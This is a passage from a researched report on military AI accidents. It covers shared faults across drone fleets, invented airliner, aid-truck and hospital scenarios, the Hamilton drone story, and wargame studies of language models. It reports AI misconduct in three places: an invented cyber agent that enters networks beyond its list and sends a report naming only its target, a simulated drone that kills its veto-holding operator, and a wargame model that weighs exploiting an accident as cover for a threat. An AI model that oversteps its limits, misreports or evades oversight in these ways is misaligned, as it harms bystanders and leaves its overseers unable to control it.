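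Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. An operator who must approve each attack can stop a malfunctioning weapon before its first mistake or right after it. An autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. If other weapons of the same type have the same weakness, large numbers could fail at once, and Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which they attack their own side. He lists hacking, enemy manipulation, software errors and unexpected interactions with the environment as possible causes.

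The average number of failures can hide this danger. Imagine a fleet of 1,000 drones on one mission. In one case, each drone has an independent 1 percent chance of failing. In the other, all the drones share a fault, and there is a 1 percent chance that conditions on the mission will trigger it in every drone.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
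| Chance that no drone fails | about 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 20 fail | less than 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1% |

A commander can plan for independent failures by sending a few extra drones and keeping them away from friendly troops. The shared fault is harder to plan for because, on average, it causes no problems on 99 missions out of 100 and makes the whole fleet fail on the other one.

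A shared fault is also harder to find in testing. If the fleet flies 50 missions, there is about a 60 percent chance that nobody will see the fault. The testers would then have 50,000 successful flights, but the drones on each mission met the same conditions, so for this fault there were only 50 independent trials. The rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials, gives an upper limit of about 6 percent on the failure rate. Testers who counted every flight as an independent trial would calculate a limit of 0.006 percent.

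Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. A drone flying over a forest may never encounter the object that confuses a drone over a town, and operators who launch 20 at a time may notice a problem and ground the rest. Shared software, maps and updates make simultaneous failure more likely. An enemy with a working decoy does too, because it can trigger the fault deliberately, which raises the chance of the fault above 1 percent.

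Armed forces can reduce the risk by installing an update on a few drones first, or by using software from different developers, but neither method eliminates it. The first drones may not encounter the conditions that trigger the fault, and separate programs can make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on the same pictures. Similarly, if one agent in planning software proposes targets and a second agent using the same language model checks them, the second may accept a false inference for the same reason that the first made it.

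The evidence on automation bias weakens Scharre's case for keeping a person in the loop but does not refute it. An operator who trusts the software may approve several bad attacks before noticing a pattern. But if approving each attack takes a minute, a faulty fleet can carry out at most ten attacks per operator in ten minutes, which leaves some time to stop it. This protection disappears if one approval covers the whole fleet.

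### Systems that react to one another

Several automated systems can also cause an accident when none of them is faulty, because each responds to what the others do. The best-documented example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September.

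According to the regulators, an investment fund used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate based on the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards.

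The fund's program followed its users' instructions. The danger came from using trading volume as a sign of demand when other programs were producing much of that volume. Others have disputed how much this sale mattered. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, and said his fake orders had contributed to the crash, so deception may also have played a part.

A military version might begin when one side's drones turn sharply to avoid a collision. The other side's automated air defences classify the turn as the start of an attack and fire. The drones' software detects the launch and attacks the battery that fired, and a neighbouring battery responds by firing at every drone in range. If each system takes two seconds to respond to the last move, there will be 30 moves in the first minute, before an officer has worked out what the first one meant. The two governments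 might then also mistake the exchange for a deliberate attack.

No public record describes a military accident of this kind between opposing automated systems. The closest case among the older accidents happened in 2003, when Patriot radars on the same side produced a false missile track, but a human operator approved the shot.

War differs from the stock market in several ways, some of which suggest that a chain reaction would be less dangerous in war. Trading programs can exchange thousands of contracts in seconds at almost no cost, while drones need time to fly and missile batteries run out of ammunition. Many traders also watch the same prices, whereas weapons spread across a front may not detect one another. A military chain reaction would therefore probably be slower and might stop by itself.

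Other differences make war more dangerous than trading. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no neutral body can pause both sides' weapons. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices after the flash crash, whereas deaths can't be reversed. Enemies keep their software secret, so neither side can test how its systems will interact with the other's. Each side could build in its own pause, for example by requiring a person to renew permission after a set number of shots. But if an attack is real, the side that pauses may lose the battery it was trying to protect.

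## What would a plausible mishap look like from start to finish?

No public record describes a chain reaction between two sides' automated weapons, so a scenario built around one would be partly guesswork. By a stricter standard, a scenario is plausible only if every step has occurred in a real case or a published test, and no step requires an ability that systems in service lack.

Every event in a scenario that passes this test has already happened somewhere, but the scenario may still be unlikely because the events may never have happened together. The test also rejects some accidents that could happen. An analyst who applied it in 1990 would probably have dismissed the idea that a clock error could disable a Patriot battery, as one did at Dhahran in 1991. But anyone who doubts a scenario that passes has to dispute the combination of events, since each has a precedent.

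### An air-defence battery fires on an airliner

The main precedent is the loss of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 on 8 January 2020. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a little over four hours earlier and expected a counterattack. It put missile batteries on high alert near Tehran's international airport but kept the airspace over the city open. An IRGC battery fired two missiles at the airliner soon after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

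The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reconstructs one mishap in detail. The operator had probably failed to align the missile launcher's direction indicator, which was about 105 degrees off (107 according to Janes, a defence publisher). The airliner was coming from the airport, which was to the southeast, but on the operator's display it would have appeared to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. Iran said the operator could not reach his command centre and fired without the approval he needed. In a 2020 report quoted by CKOM, a Canadian radio station, Iranian officials said of these errors, "If each had not arisen, the aircraft would not have been targeted." Nothing in the Canadian or Iranian accounts suggests that machine learning played a part.

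Suppose a similar battery guards an air base near a civil airport, and its software labels radar tracks with a learned classifier. Two weeks ago the developers updated the classifier because cruise missiles had slipped past another battery. They added many recordings of low-flying missiles and hardly any of airliners, and the new version caught more missiles in tests.

The country has just attacked a neighbour and expects retaliation. The airport is still open, but controllers have moved the departure route away from the border, so airliners now pass the battery at low altitude and from an unusual direction. A similar change may have confused Israeli troops in May 2026. *Israel acknowledges firing at civilian aircraft over occupied West Bank* (Arnaout, 2026) reports that they shot at a civilian aircraft bound for Ben Gurion Airport after mistaking it for a drone. Controllers had diverted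 flights eastward, which brought them low over the area. No damage or injuries were reported.

At 5:40 a.m. an airliner takes off with a faulty transponder, the device that answers radio queries with an aircraft's identity. The classifier labels the airliner a cruise missile, with a score of 94 percent. The air-defence crew have about a minute to decide whether to fire. They call the command centre, which has the flight plan, but the line is overloaded and nobody answers. The officer in charge fires two missiles at the airliner, killing all 148 people on board.

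The airport first reports an engine fire. Within an hour the missile crew learn from the control tower what they have hit, and their commander tells superiors, but the defence ministry denies that anyone fired a missile. Flight-tracking websites are little help because they depend on transponder signals. By evening, residents have posted video of the missiles, foreign governments say they detected a launch, and airlines have begun to cancel flights. The real case went much the same way. Canada confronted Iran with the evidence on 9 January, the day after the shootdown, and two days later an IRGC commander publicly described how his units had been ready to fire.

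The first official account may also be wrong because nobody has checked it properly. On 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers protecting Ukrainian trainees at the Borris camp fired 43 shots at what they took for drones. According to Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe*, the army's report put the shooting about ten minutes after a passenger plane had flown over at 2,800 metres. The Danish broadcaster TV2 then found evidence against that timeline, including a text message quoted in the title of sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026). *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (Grimnes, 2026) reports that the army chief, Peter Boysen, conceded on 1 October 2026 that the soldiers had fired as the airliner passed, though not towards it. The correction took a year, even though nobody had died and there was no classified software to examine.

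In the invented case, the battery would hold the radar tracks, the classifier's labels and scores, and a log of the crew's inputs. The airliner's flight recorders, the control tower's tapes and civil radar data would show where the aircraft was. Some evidence could disappear quickly, because the next update might overwrite the classifier and someone might clear the crash site, as Iran did when it bulldozed the site of flight 752 before investigators arrived.

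### Jammed drones hit aid trucks

A unit launches 12 loitering munitions that all carry the same guidance model, trained to recognise military trucks in camera images. An operator normally confirms each attack by radio. If the link fails, a munition may attack any vehicle that matches the approved type inside the approved area for the next 20 minutes.

The target is a supply column on a road behind the front. An aid agency has told the army which route its seven trucks will take, but a damaged bridge forces the trucks onto the supply column's road. The agency reports the change to a liaison office, which does not pass it on in time.

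The operator approves the attack. The military trucks leave the road and hide under trees, and then the enemy jams the link. When the liaison office finally calls, the operator tries to cancel the attack, but the drones cannot receive the order. The aid trucks are canvas-covered and driving in line on a military supply road, much like the trucks in the training pictures, and every drone classifies them as military. If the drones strike 20 seconds apart, the attack is over in about four minutes.

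Nine drivers and aid workers die. The agency stops its deliveries, and the loss of food may eventually harm more people than the drones did.

The unit at first reports a successful strike on a supply column, because the last images it received showed one. Within hours the agency publishes photographs of its burnt trucks. Some officers suspect that the enemy fed the drones false signals. Before it knows what went wrong, the army must decide whether to ground several hundred other drones with the same guidance model, and grounding them would weaken the front.

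Each drone destroys its camera and memory on impact. The surviving evidence is the launch order, the video up to the moment of jamming, the agency's messages, and the copies of the guidance model in unused drones.

People have already made mistakes of this kind without a guidance model. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza, although the charity had coordinated its route with the army. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) describes the nearest precedent for a software fault that affects several aircraft at once. In February 2007 six American F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when they lost their navigation, their fuel systems and some of their communications at the international date line. Part of their code apparently could not handle the change of date. The jets got home, and engineers soon fixed the fault.

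### A cyber agent disables a hospital network

A military cyber unit uses a language-model agent to help disrupt an enemy's supply network. An officer approves the task and a list of networks the agent may enter. A hospital group in a neutral country depends on a company that also serves the enemy's supply network, but nobody in the unit knows this.

The agent cannot finish the task within the list, so it continues outside the list, and the hospitals' computers stop working. The supervising officer sees a short progress report that mentions only the intended target.

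Eleven hospitals lose access to patient records and laboratory results. Staff keep records on paper, surgeons postpone operations and ambulances take patients to hospitals farther away. Several patients die after late treatment, but in most cases doctors cannot tell whether the delay caused the death.

The hospitals assume criminals have attacked them and wait for a ransom demand, which never comes. That night an analyst in the cyber unit reads about the outage and notices that its timing matches the operation's. Only a few dozen people know the operation exists. Telling the hospitals what happened would help them restore their systems sooner, but it would also reveal the operation, so the analyst's superiors spend the rest of the first day arguing about whether to tell them.

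The unit has the officer's approval, the list of permitted networks and, if someone switched logging on, a record of the agent's actions. The hospitals have their own network logs. The unit's records are secret and the hospitals' logs are in another country, so for now nobody can combine them.

The closest precedents for the agent's behaviour are the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents during security tests. The damage to hospitals has an older precedent in NotPetya, a destructive program that spread in 2017 from Ukraine to companies in many countries and to hospitals in the United States. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for it.

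### How close the precedents are

| Scenario | Link | Closest precedent | How close it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | An airport stays open beside batteries on alert | Tehran, 2020 | The same situation |
| Airliner | A changed route brings airliners low over troops | West Bank, 2026 | The same, but soldiers misidentified the aircraft without a classifier |
| Airliner | No identification signal reaches the crew | Tornado, 2003; Gettysburg, 2024 | The same problem with military aircraft |
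| Airliner | An update makes the classifier worse at recognising what it left out | Shaya's radar experiment, 2026 | A laboratory test on civilian vehicles |
| Airliner | The classifier gives a wrong label a high score | US Air Force test, 2021 | A test of an experimental program |
| Airliner | The crew cannot reach the command centre | Tehran, 2020 | The same, if Iran's account is true |
| Airliner | The crew fires on the software's recommendation | Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | The same behaviour with older software |
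| Drones | A drone can choose targets without a link | Russia's V2U, 2025 | An ability reported by Ukrainian intelligence |
| Drones | An army attacks aid workers whose route it knew | Gaza, 2024 | The same harm, but people chose the targets |
| Drones | An image model misidentifies vehicles in new surroundings | Shaya's radar experiment, 2026 | A laboratory test with radar, not cameras |
| Drones | One fault affects several aircraft at once | F-22s, 2007 | A real shared fault, but not in targeting |
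| Hospital | Armed forces give agents consequential tasks | Pentagon's planned agent network, 2026 | Announced for battle management, and not shown to be in use |
| Hospital | An agent enters networks outside its task | Company tests, July 2026 | Real break-ins by companies' agents, not military ones |
| Hospital | A cyber operation disables hospitals abroad | NotPetya, 2017 | The same harm from ordinary software |

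### The weakest links, and what would have stopped each accident

The classifier's error is the part of the airliner scenario with the least evidence behind it. There is no public case of a learned classifier in a working battery mistaking an airliner for a missile. A sceptic could add that airliners are the easiest aircraft to record, so competent developers would test an update on thousands of them. But those recordings would mostly come from normal routes, and the error in the scenario occurs on a new route.

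Closing the airspace would have prevented the accident whatever the cause of the misidentification. The Canadian analysts made the same criticism of Iran, which kept the airspace open and relied on a single safeguard for departures from Tehran, military approval of each take-off. Civil radar data on flight 752 reached a military coordination centre, but according to *Command and Control Failures*, a part of the Canadian report, Iran has not shown that anyone passed the data to the battery. Nine other flights had left the airport earlier that day, and several had probably also appeared to come from the wrong direction, which gave the battery's commanders chances to notice the misalignment. In the invented case, the army could have run the new classifier alongside the old one for two weeks without letting it influence the crew. If any airliners had used the new route in that time, comparing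 the two classifiers' labels might have exposed the fault.

The shared targeting error is the least supported step in the drone scenario, because the F-22s lost their systems but did not attack anything. The drones would have spared the trucks if they had broken off when they lost their link. Directive 3000.09 would not necessarily have required this, because the drones stayed within the time and area their commander intended. A time limit of two minutes instead of 20 might also have spared the aid trucks, if they arrived later than that. The disadvantage is that the enemy could then protect its real supply columns by jamming, and resistance to jamming is a major reason for giving drones autonomy.

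The hospital scenario is the least certain of the three because no public evidence shows an armed force giving an agent this much freedom on live networks. It passes the test only if "systems in service" includes commercial ones. Blocking every network not on the list with a barrier outside the agent's control would have been more likely to stop the accident than a written instruction. Such barriers can fail too, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests showed.

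### The missile-defence example in "AI Accidents"

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, includes a set of short scenarios. In one of them, a fictional American missile-defence system called Global Eye can launch interceptors by itself when it detects a missile. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait creates a glare on the horizon, which the software misidentifies as a series of missile launches. Global Eye fires. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, thinking they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

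The false detection passes the test easily. Arnold and Toner drew on the Vincennes shootdown and a 1983 false alarm, in which Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false. The automatic launch is harder to accept. A Patriot battery can launch automatically at short range, but no public evidence shows that the United States has given the same authority to a system that watches for intercontinental attacks. The retaliatory strike, which makes the scenario a catastrophe rather than a wasteful and frightening accident, fails the test because no known false warning has led to one.

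Arnold and Toner used a looser standard, calling their scenarios fictional but plausible and allowing technology that "likely soon will" exist. Their glare example still shows a realistic kind of failure. Toner told Tadjdeh, in *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*, that a top concern for the military was robustness, meaning whether a system still works on unexpected inputs.

Another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios is closer to plausible. Insurgents steal the code of an Air Force targeting program and use it to design patterns that the program will classify as "enemy" or "non-enemy". They paint the "enemy" patterns on school buses and the "non-enemy" patterns on their own vehicles, and analysts order strikes that kill 140 children. Arnold and Toner cite an experiment in which a few small stickers made computer vision systems ignore stop signs. The scenario's doubtful assumption is that a painted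 pattern would reliably fool the program when seen from a moving aircraft.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known scenario was first presented as fact. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missiles. A human operator had the final say on each attack. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because his refusals kept it from earning points, and when its trainers deducted points for killing him, it destroyed the communication tower he used to give orders.

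Hamilton later conceded that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. According to the society's correction, which PolitiFact quotes, the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton added that nobody would need to run it "to realize that this is a plausible outcome".

He was right about the underlying problem, which is that a score can leave out something its developers care about. Penalizing one bad action may only lead the program to another. As Wood points out, the drone in the story was under human control, since the operator could veto every attack. But a veto offers little protection if training rewards the program for getting around it.

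The early part of the story could happen in a carelessly designed simulation, but only if the drone could destroy the simulated operator, his death lifted the veto, and the drone kept earning points afterwards. Under those conditions, a program trained by trial and error might well learn to kill him.

The story fails the test when applied to a real weapon. A real drone would have to find its operator, who might be hundreds of miles away, identify him as the source of the refusals, and attack him while his colleagues tried to stop it. No publicly known weapon has these abilities, and one that did would exceed intermediate capability.

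Wood makes a different objection, that a drone which fired on its operator in testing would not pass the reviews in Directive 3000.09. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, told Stratton and Kehrt that testing AI systems in all relevant environments is very difficult. Wood's argument is stronger for Hamilton's drone, because a program that gained points by killing its operator would probably do so in most runs, so even a short test would reveal it. Boudreaux's point matters more for faults, such as the misread airliner, that appear only in unusual conditions.

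### Why there is no credible yearly probability

One way to estimate the chance of an accident is to multiply the chances of its links. Suppose that five things must go wrong on the same flight before a battery shoots down an airliner, and that experts can say only that each has a chance between 1 and 10 percent. The combined chance is then somewhere between

0.01^5 = 1 in 10 billion

and

0.1^5 = 1 in 100,000

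for each flight. At an airport with 100,000 flights a year, that is anything from one accident in 100,000 years to one every year. The links are not independent either. A night of high alert can overload the command centre's lines and also make the crew more willing to fire, so multiplying separate estimates would probably give too low a figure.

The other way is to divide the number of past accidents by the number of times armed forces have used such systems. Neither number is available. AI's part in an accident may come out only years later, as at Barisha, and the Pentagon keeps its use of Maven in strikes secret. The AI Incident Database, which CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* draws on, holds reports of hundreds of real incidents, but it can't include accidents that armed forces have kept secret, and it doesn't show how often systems worked normally. Arnold and Toner recommended a shared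 record of accidents and near misses like the one American aviation investigators keep. Wood warns that public pressure on developers to avoid mistakes may only lead teams to reveal fewer of them.

If batteries with learned classifiers operated for five years without shooting down an airliner, that record would not show that such errors are rare. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on their rate would still be 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 a year, or more than one every two years. Each major update would also make the earlier years less informative. Armed forces shot down airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020, but these cases cannot show whether learned classifiers will make such errors more or less common.

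Comparisons of risk are easier to defend than estimates of probability. An air-defense battery on high alert endangers airliners more near an open airport than near a closed one, and a government can act on this without knowing how likely an accident is in either case.

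## Could another country mistake the accident for an attack?

An accident in peacetime may do most of its harm afterwards, if a rival government mistakes it for an attack and retaliates. Governments have disagreed about intent before. Iran never accepted that USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 by mistake. Intent is harder to judge with uncrewed systems, because a person may not have ordered a dangerous manoeuvre.

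### A collision at a disputed reef

Suppose two countries, Arvia and Belland, both claim a reef. Arvian patrol boats have shadowed Belland's survey ships there for months. At 2:10 a.m., an uncrewed Arvian patrol boat is following an uncrewed survey vessel from Belland when the vessel slows to lower a sensor. The patrol boat's software steers left to pass. The survey vessel's software also steers left, to get out of the way, and the patrol boat hits the vessel's side at 25 knots. The survey vessel sinks in four minutes. Nobody is hurt, and each program worked as its developers intended. The nearest precedent is the 2025 test off California in which one American drone boat struck another, though the boat that was struck had stopped.

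| | Arvia, whose boat is damaged but afloat | Belland, whose vessel sank |
|---|---|---|
| After one hour | A radar track, poor video sent by satellite, and an operator who denies ordering the turn | A last position, a collision alarm and then silence, which could also mean a mine or a torpedo |
| After one day | The boat's full log, interviews with the operator and his superiors, and the engineers' first theory | Debris, satellite images and a fisherman's video of the patrol boat hitting the survey vessel, whose own log is on the seabed |

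After an hour, neither government knows much. By the next day, Arvia has good reason to believe that the collision was an accident. Belland also has good new evidence, but it shows only that the Arvian boat struck the survey vessel. Belland's officials will probably interpret that evidence in light of the months of shadowing.

### Why "the software did it" is easy to claim and hard to prove

Arvia's foreign minister calls Belland and blames the software for the ramming. A government that had ordered the ramming would probably say the same, so Belland learns little from the call.

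Arvia could hand over the log, but Belland would suspect that Arvian engineers had edited it. Arms inspectors can often avoid this problem by measuring something physical. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable test exists for AI, and methods of examining the inside of a neural network do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

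Even a genuine log showing that software initiated the turn would not settle the question of intent, because people chose the software's settings. If an Arvian admiral had cut the minimum passing distance from 500 metres to 50 to frighten survey crews, the collision would be an accident caused by deliberate intimidation.

Arvia also has reasons to keep the log secret. The log would reveal how far the boat's radar can see, how the software classifies Belland's vessels and what makes the boat give way, all of which Belland could exploit. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) observes that states often avoid security agreements that require much openness about their capabilities. As a compromise, Arvia could publish a digital fingerprint of the log within the hour. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Arvia could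 later show the log to a neutral expert and prove that nobody had edited it since the fingerprint was published, though not that the log was genuine to begin with.

Publishing evidence does not always end a dispute. In March 2023 the United States accused a Russian fighter of hitting the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea. Russia denied any contact. The American military released the drone's video two days later, but the picture had broken up at the moment of the alleged collision, and Russia continued to deny it.

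That incident did not lead to fighting, and there is other evidence that governments respond less strongly when no crew has died. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The most likely result of the collision at the reef is therefore an angry protest.

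The danger would grow if both countries sent more vessels. Shoker and colleagues use the term "unintentional conflict" for cases in which uncertainty about how algorithms behave keeps states from signalling clearly to each other. For example, Arvia might promise to withdraw its other patrol boats, but one that has lost its link could stay near the wreck. Belland would then think Arvia had broken its promise and might fire on the boat.

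### The false missile warning of 1983

Belland can wait for more evidence because no missile is on its way. Soviet officers had much less time on 26 September 1983, when their satellite system reported an American missile launch and then four more. Tension was already high, as a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, later gave several reasons for judging the warning to be false. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the system, which was new. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches either, but it could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, so the lack of confirmation proved little in the first minutes. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. The popular description of him as the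 only person standing between the world and nuclear war therefore exaggerates his role.

The satellite warning was already automated in 1983. The delay came from Petrov, who had to judge the warning before it went further. He could compare it with other evidence and with his idea of what an attack would look like. Newer software might do part of this job better, since it could compare satellite and radar data in seconds and might have rejected the false alarm sooner than he did.

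But the software's developers would have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train or test it on. Real attacks are also so rare that almost every alarm would be false. If the software showed the officer a 97 percent probability of attack, based on several sensors at once, he would have less reason for doubt than Petrov had. The delay would also disappear if the software warned every commander at once. The delay would remain only if designers kept a separate source of evidence and commanders gave someone the time and authority to reject the warning.

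### Language models in simulated crises

A language model might also influence how a government understands an accident. If it summarises the reports from the reef and writes that the patrol boat "rammed" the survey vessel, a minister may think of an attack before seeing any evidence. Most experiments have tested a more extreme arrangement, in which the model chooses or recommends the country's next move.

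Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the 2024 experiment in which all five models tended to escalate at first. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, led eight countries for 14 simulated days, while another model simulated the consequences of their decisions. Some arms races developed, and a few ended in nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, whereas Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, say only that they could be more aggressive and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

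Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each leading a fictional nuclear power. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

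At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The other side de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and just one of those was a deliberate choice.

Accidents caused the other two all-out wars. Payne's program gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. The program told the model that made the move about the accident, but showed its opponent only the action. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of the two wars and a series of tactical strikes in the other. The accident rule turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and population.

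Arvia and Belland are in a similar position, since only Arvia can know that it did not order the collision. Payne's models were free to admit an accident publicly, but some considered how to exploit it instead. Claude reasoned that its opponent might take an accident for part of a deliberate strategy, and that this mistake could provide cover for a nuclear threat. A human government might also let a rival believe that an accident was a show of strength. Payne set the accident rate, so it doesn't show how often real weapons would have accidents.

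One objection to such experiments is that they reward escalation. In Payne's games, the side that escalated further usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model could win by destroying its opponent's capital. In one of the seven scenarios, the models were also told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those it played against other models.

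Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. This is good evidence that the rules did not fully determine the outcome, but the bias towards escalation remains. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with confidence.

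Jensen and colleagues used a less dramatic design, with no score and no opponent. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which sells AI for military planning. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios. In each, the model advised a real, named nuclear-armed state and chose one of five responses. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

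A rate of 1.9 percent seems very far from Payne's 95 percent, but Payne counted games, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had a 1.9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.981^31 ≈ 0.45

or 45 percent. Counting by game therefore explains much of the gap, and the scoring and the pressure of a continuing crisis may explain a good part of the rest. The models and options also differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

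Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the possible answers in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Two officials who asked the same model the same question could easily get different advice, and neither would know unless they compared answers.

No state is known to let a language model decide whether to retaliate. All the nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions. The experiments therefore do not reliably predict what a government would do after the collision, but they are a good reason to ask a model the same question several times before showing its answer to a minister.

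### Agreements on incidents at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when their crewed ships harassed each other and sometimes collided. In May 1972 they signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It required ships to stay well clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. The two navies exchanged information about collisions through their naval attachés and met every year to review problems.

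Much of this could work for uncrewed vessels because the rules cover behaviour that others can observe. If Arvia and Belland had agreed that a vessel following another must stay 500 metres behind it, Arvia's boat would have broken the rule whether a person or a program was steering. Arvia could apologise and pay for the lost vessel without having to prove what caused the turn. The 1972 agreement set no fixed distance and left more to captains' judgment.

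In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces, and it could include sharing information about deployments in disputed areas. Part of the aim is to make it clearer how far people intended a machine's movements. But predictable software is easier to exploit. If Belland knows that Arvian boats always give way at 500 metres, it can use its own vessels to push them away from the reef. Both sides might still prefer such rules to regular collisions.

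A hotline would be quicker to set up because it requires no agreement on behaviour. It lets Arvia explain what happened before Belland's ships reach the wreck, although it cannot prove that the explanation is true. Arvia could also offer something that a government planning further attacks would be reluctant to give, such as a verifiable withdrawal or a joint salvage operation.

### The US-China incident channel

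At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications, which might be more useful than the AI channel after a collision between drones. The White House did not say when the AI channel would open. It also did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

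Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had civilian accidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings mentioned an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided possible incidents into unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A collision between naval drones fits neither of her categories, so the two governments would have to include military accidents explicitly.

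The channel appears to have made little progress since September. On 11 November, a coming dialogue in Shenzhen was still expected to create it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next day Trump said the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, without explaining what they would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

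Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions. Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, a patrol boat's turn is hardly a major military action. Press coverage up to late November does not report that the incident channel is open or has been used.

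Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officials could rehearse a scenario like the reef collision before the channel opens. They would have to decide who makes the first call, how soon, and which parts of a vessel's log they are willing to send.

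## Who would investigate, and under what rules?

Before Arvia could show its patrol boat's log to anyone, somebody would have to secure and interpret it. In the United States, the armed forces mostly do this work themselves. The kind of inquiry they open depends largely on who was hurt and whether an enemy was involved. The same classifier fault could therefore lead to a thorough engineering study after a crash in training, but only a brief assessment after a strike abroad.

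### The main American inquiries

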